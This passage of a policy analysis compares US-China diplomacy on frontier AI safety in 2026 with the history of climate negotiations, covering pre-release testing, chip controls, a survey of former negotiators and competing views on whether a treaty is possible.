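Chinese laboratories also do much less testing for extreme risks than American ones. Sheehan suggests that heavy official requirements leave them with little interest in voluntary tests, while American companies, which have few legal duties, have put more effort into voluntary testing. Gewirtz expects Beijing to tighten its control eventually, as it did with the big internet companies after years of worrying mainly about censorship. That would be a real change in Chinese policy, but it would not depend on American actions.

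### American testing, chip controls and Trump's changes of mind

The Trump administration was late to support pre-release testing. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

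The withdrawal matters for any future agreement because it showed that an American president can take a leading company's best models off the market without a new law. Treaty negotiators took decades to find anything comparable for emissions. But the government has published no standard that models must meet, and by early November it was refusing to release information about the framework. A president can also drop this kind of control as easily as he adopted it.

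Trump's statements changed several times in ten weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. In Shenzhen he endorsed minimum guardrails, and on the same day he promised to block strong regulation.

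These statements are less contradictory than they look. Trump has accepted warnings and vague safeguards but has consistently rejected anything that might make the United States lose its lead in AI. President Bush took roughly the same position on emissions in 2001, though he was protecting economic growth rather than a lead. Trump's position leaves room for agreements on crisis communication but very little for a limit on what American laboratories may build.

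Chip policy moved in the opposite direction from the summits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as one of several threats to the improvement in relations. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Washington is therefore limiting Chinese AI without China's consent, and the limit does not apply to the United States.

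### How the steps compare

| Step | Kind | What it asks of the two governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Talk | Nothing specific |
| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Talk | Nothing |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Shared limit, not binding | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Domestic rules | Guidance for Chinese standards |
| American pre-release access, June 2026 | Domestic rules | Voluntary on paper, with force behind it |
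| Incident channel, September 2026 | Talk | Warnings, with no published threshold |
| American chip controls, November 2026 | Domestic rules aimed at China | Chinese companies get fewer advanced chips |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Shared limit, on the American account only | Humans take part in major military decisions |

Nothing in the table restricts how capable an AI system either country may build. The two possible shared limits concern military uses of AI, where the climate analogy fits worst.

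The most likely next step is to coordinate the two countries' domestic rules. Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin that the dialogue turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries now examine at least some models before release, so they could agree on a few tests that each would run on its own companies' models. This would resemble the Paris Agreement, since each government would supervise itself and report to the other. The agreement would probably demand little at first, because each government would propose tests that its own companies could pass.

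### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel asked two groups what an official dialogue could achieve. The first was seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who take part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, often called Track II dialogues. Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and on importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

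Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds:

- **Nuclear risk**, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding.
- **Using new AI models to find and fix holes in open-source software**, which companies in both countries rely on.

The second topic is appealing because a repair protects everyone who uses the software. It would also be hard for intelligence agencies, which would have to give up vulnerabilities they might want to exploit. Kimmel notes that it would require close cooperation.

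The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state groups such as terrorists; and nuclear risk. Neither government wants terrorists to have AI help with such weapons, so an agreement on this would not require either government to trust the other's intentions towards it.

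The survey is too small to support much more than this. Kimmel recruited the participants through professional contacts, plus some referrals for the second group. In a group of seven, one participant changing a rating from 1 to 5 would raise the average by almost 0.6 points on a 1-to-5 scale. No current official took part, and the seven former officials had all represented the same side. The gap between the groups could also reflect the participants' backgrounds, since people who have spent years in failed negotiations may expect more failure, and people who volunteer for unofficial dialogues probably believe in dialogue.

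Even so, the former officials know things that outsiders don't, and their caution is consistent with what the dialogue has produced. Suspended talks and unanswered phone calls are two kinds of failure, and Kimmel adds a third, an agreement that nobody can enforce. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not last because neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent.

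### Four views of where this leads

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects little from binding agreements and does not think they should be the immediate goal. The paper instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because it considers this vital to its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share warnings about new threats and some methods of testing for dangerous abilities. If a method also helps to build those abilities, Sheehan would weigh the safety benefit against the added capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

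In this scheme, the dialogue is meant to show each government how well the other understands the risks, which takes less trust than accepting its promises. American officials could not rely on a Chinese assurance, but after a long technical discussion they could tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. Sheehan would also keep chip controls out of the talks, arguing that a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it badly. Salib, by contrast, proposes using the threat of tighter controls to win a deal.

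Parallel safety suits risks that each country poses mainly to itself. It does less to address racing, where a government may judge that its security requires skipping a safeguard. In the stag hunt, restraint depends on confidence in the other side, and better information could raise or lower that confidence. If Chinese laboratories test as little as Sheehan says, an honest exchange of information might at first make Washington less confident.

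The policy writer Anton Leicht argues more bluntly that no major power wants a treaty. The events of 2026 mostly support this. Trump has said he does not want strong rules, and China's public proposals discuss communication, testing and human control in general terms, without a numerical limit that would stop a Chinese laboratory. If Leicht is right, drafting treaty text is a poor use of effort until governments want something different. But what governments want can change faster than outsiders expect, as the joint climate announcement of 2014 showed.

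MIRI, whose proposed treaty would stop the race altogether, is more hopeful about Beijing and has compiled a list of Chinese signals that it finds promising. Several signals since 2023 could support that optimism, including China's signature at Bletchley, the *Qiushi* essay and Xi's repeated calls for human control. They weaken the common claim that China would never discuss such limits. But a government that is behind in a race loses nothing by asking for caution, and it may gain a good deal if the leading country takes the advice. It would be more convincing if Beijing held back a Chinese model because it was dangerous, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's.

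Kimmel thinks people who hope for such a treaty have chosen the wrong precedent. China is building up its nuclear arsenal and appears to want parity with the United States before it negotiates limits. Kimmel calls this "the stronger parallel to the AI race". On this view, China might see an offer to limit AI as a disguised attempt to contain China, and would be reluctant to open its facilities to the inspections that arms control requires.

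China's lower income and smaller historical emissions entitled it to lighter duties under the climate treaties, so being behind made it easier to join. In an arms race, by contrast, a freeze makes the weaker side's position permanent. An AI agreement could avoid this by setting a cap low enough to remove the American lead, but the United States would then have a stronger reason than China to refuse.

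Kimmel's parallel does not rule out a later agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile forces once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and Chinese AI models are only about seven months behind American ones. Parity is much harder to recognise in AI, though. Each side could count the other's missile silos from space, but a government that thinks it has caught up in AI may find that its rival has a better, unreleased model.

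### The nearest point in the climate story

People who hope for a breakthrough might compare the present with 2014, the year of the joint climate announcement. In both cases, the two presidents dealt with the subject themselves, and a few officials did most of the preparation. The AI dialogue has also moved quickly, with an incident channel announced four months after the agreement in Beijing to hold talks.

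Obama and Xi had much more to build on in 2014 than the United States and China now have on AI. By then both countries had belonged to a climate treaty for two decades, had published national targets, and had agreed in Copenhagen that others could examine their reports. The figures they exchanged were for emissions, which everyone knew how to measure. On AI, the two countries have no treaty, no published national limits, and no common definition of a serious incident.

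AI diplomacy today looks more like climate diplomacy between 1988, when governments founded the IPCC, and the end of 1990, when the UN General Assembly decided to start negotiating a climate treaty. A new scientific panel on AI has delivered its first report, and governments acknowledge the danger in general terms, but no formal negotiation on limits has begun. The resemblance is imperfect because the political arguments are further along than the institutions. American senators already say that restraint is pointless unless China is bound too, a position the Senate did not vote on for climate until 1997.

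The two countries have also partly switched roles. Before the Paris Agreement, an American president pressed a reluctant China to accept limits on emissions. In 2026, Xi is asking for AI safeguards and Trump is resisting them, although neither has offered to stop any AI development.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed on which AI incidents to report and published the same text, the agreement would be roughly comparable to the duty to count emissions in the 1992 climate convention. It would not restrain either country, but it would be the first specific obligation each had accepted to the other on frontier AI.
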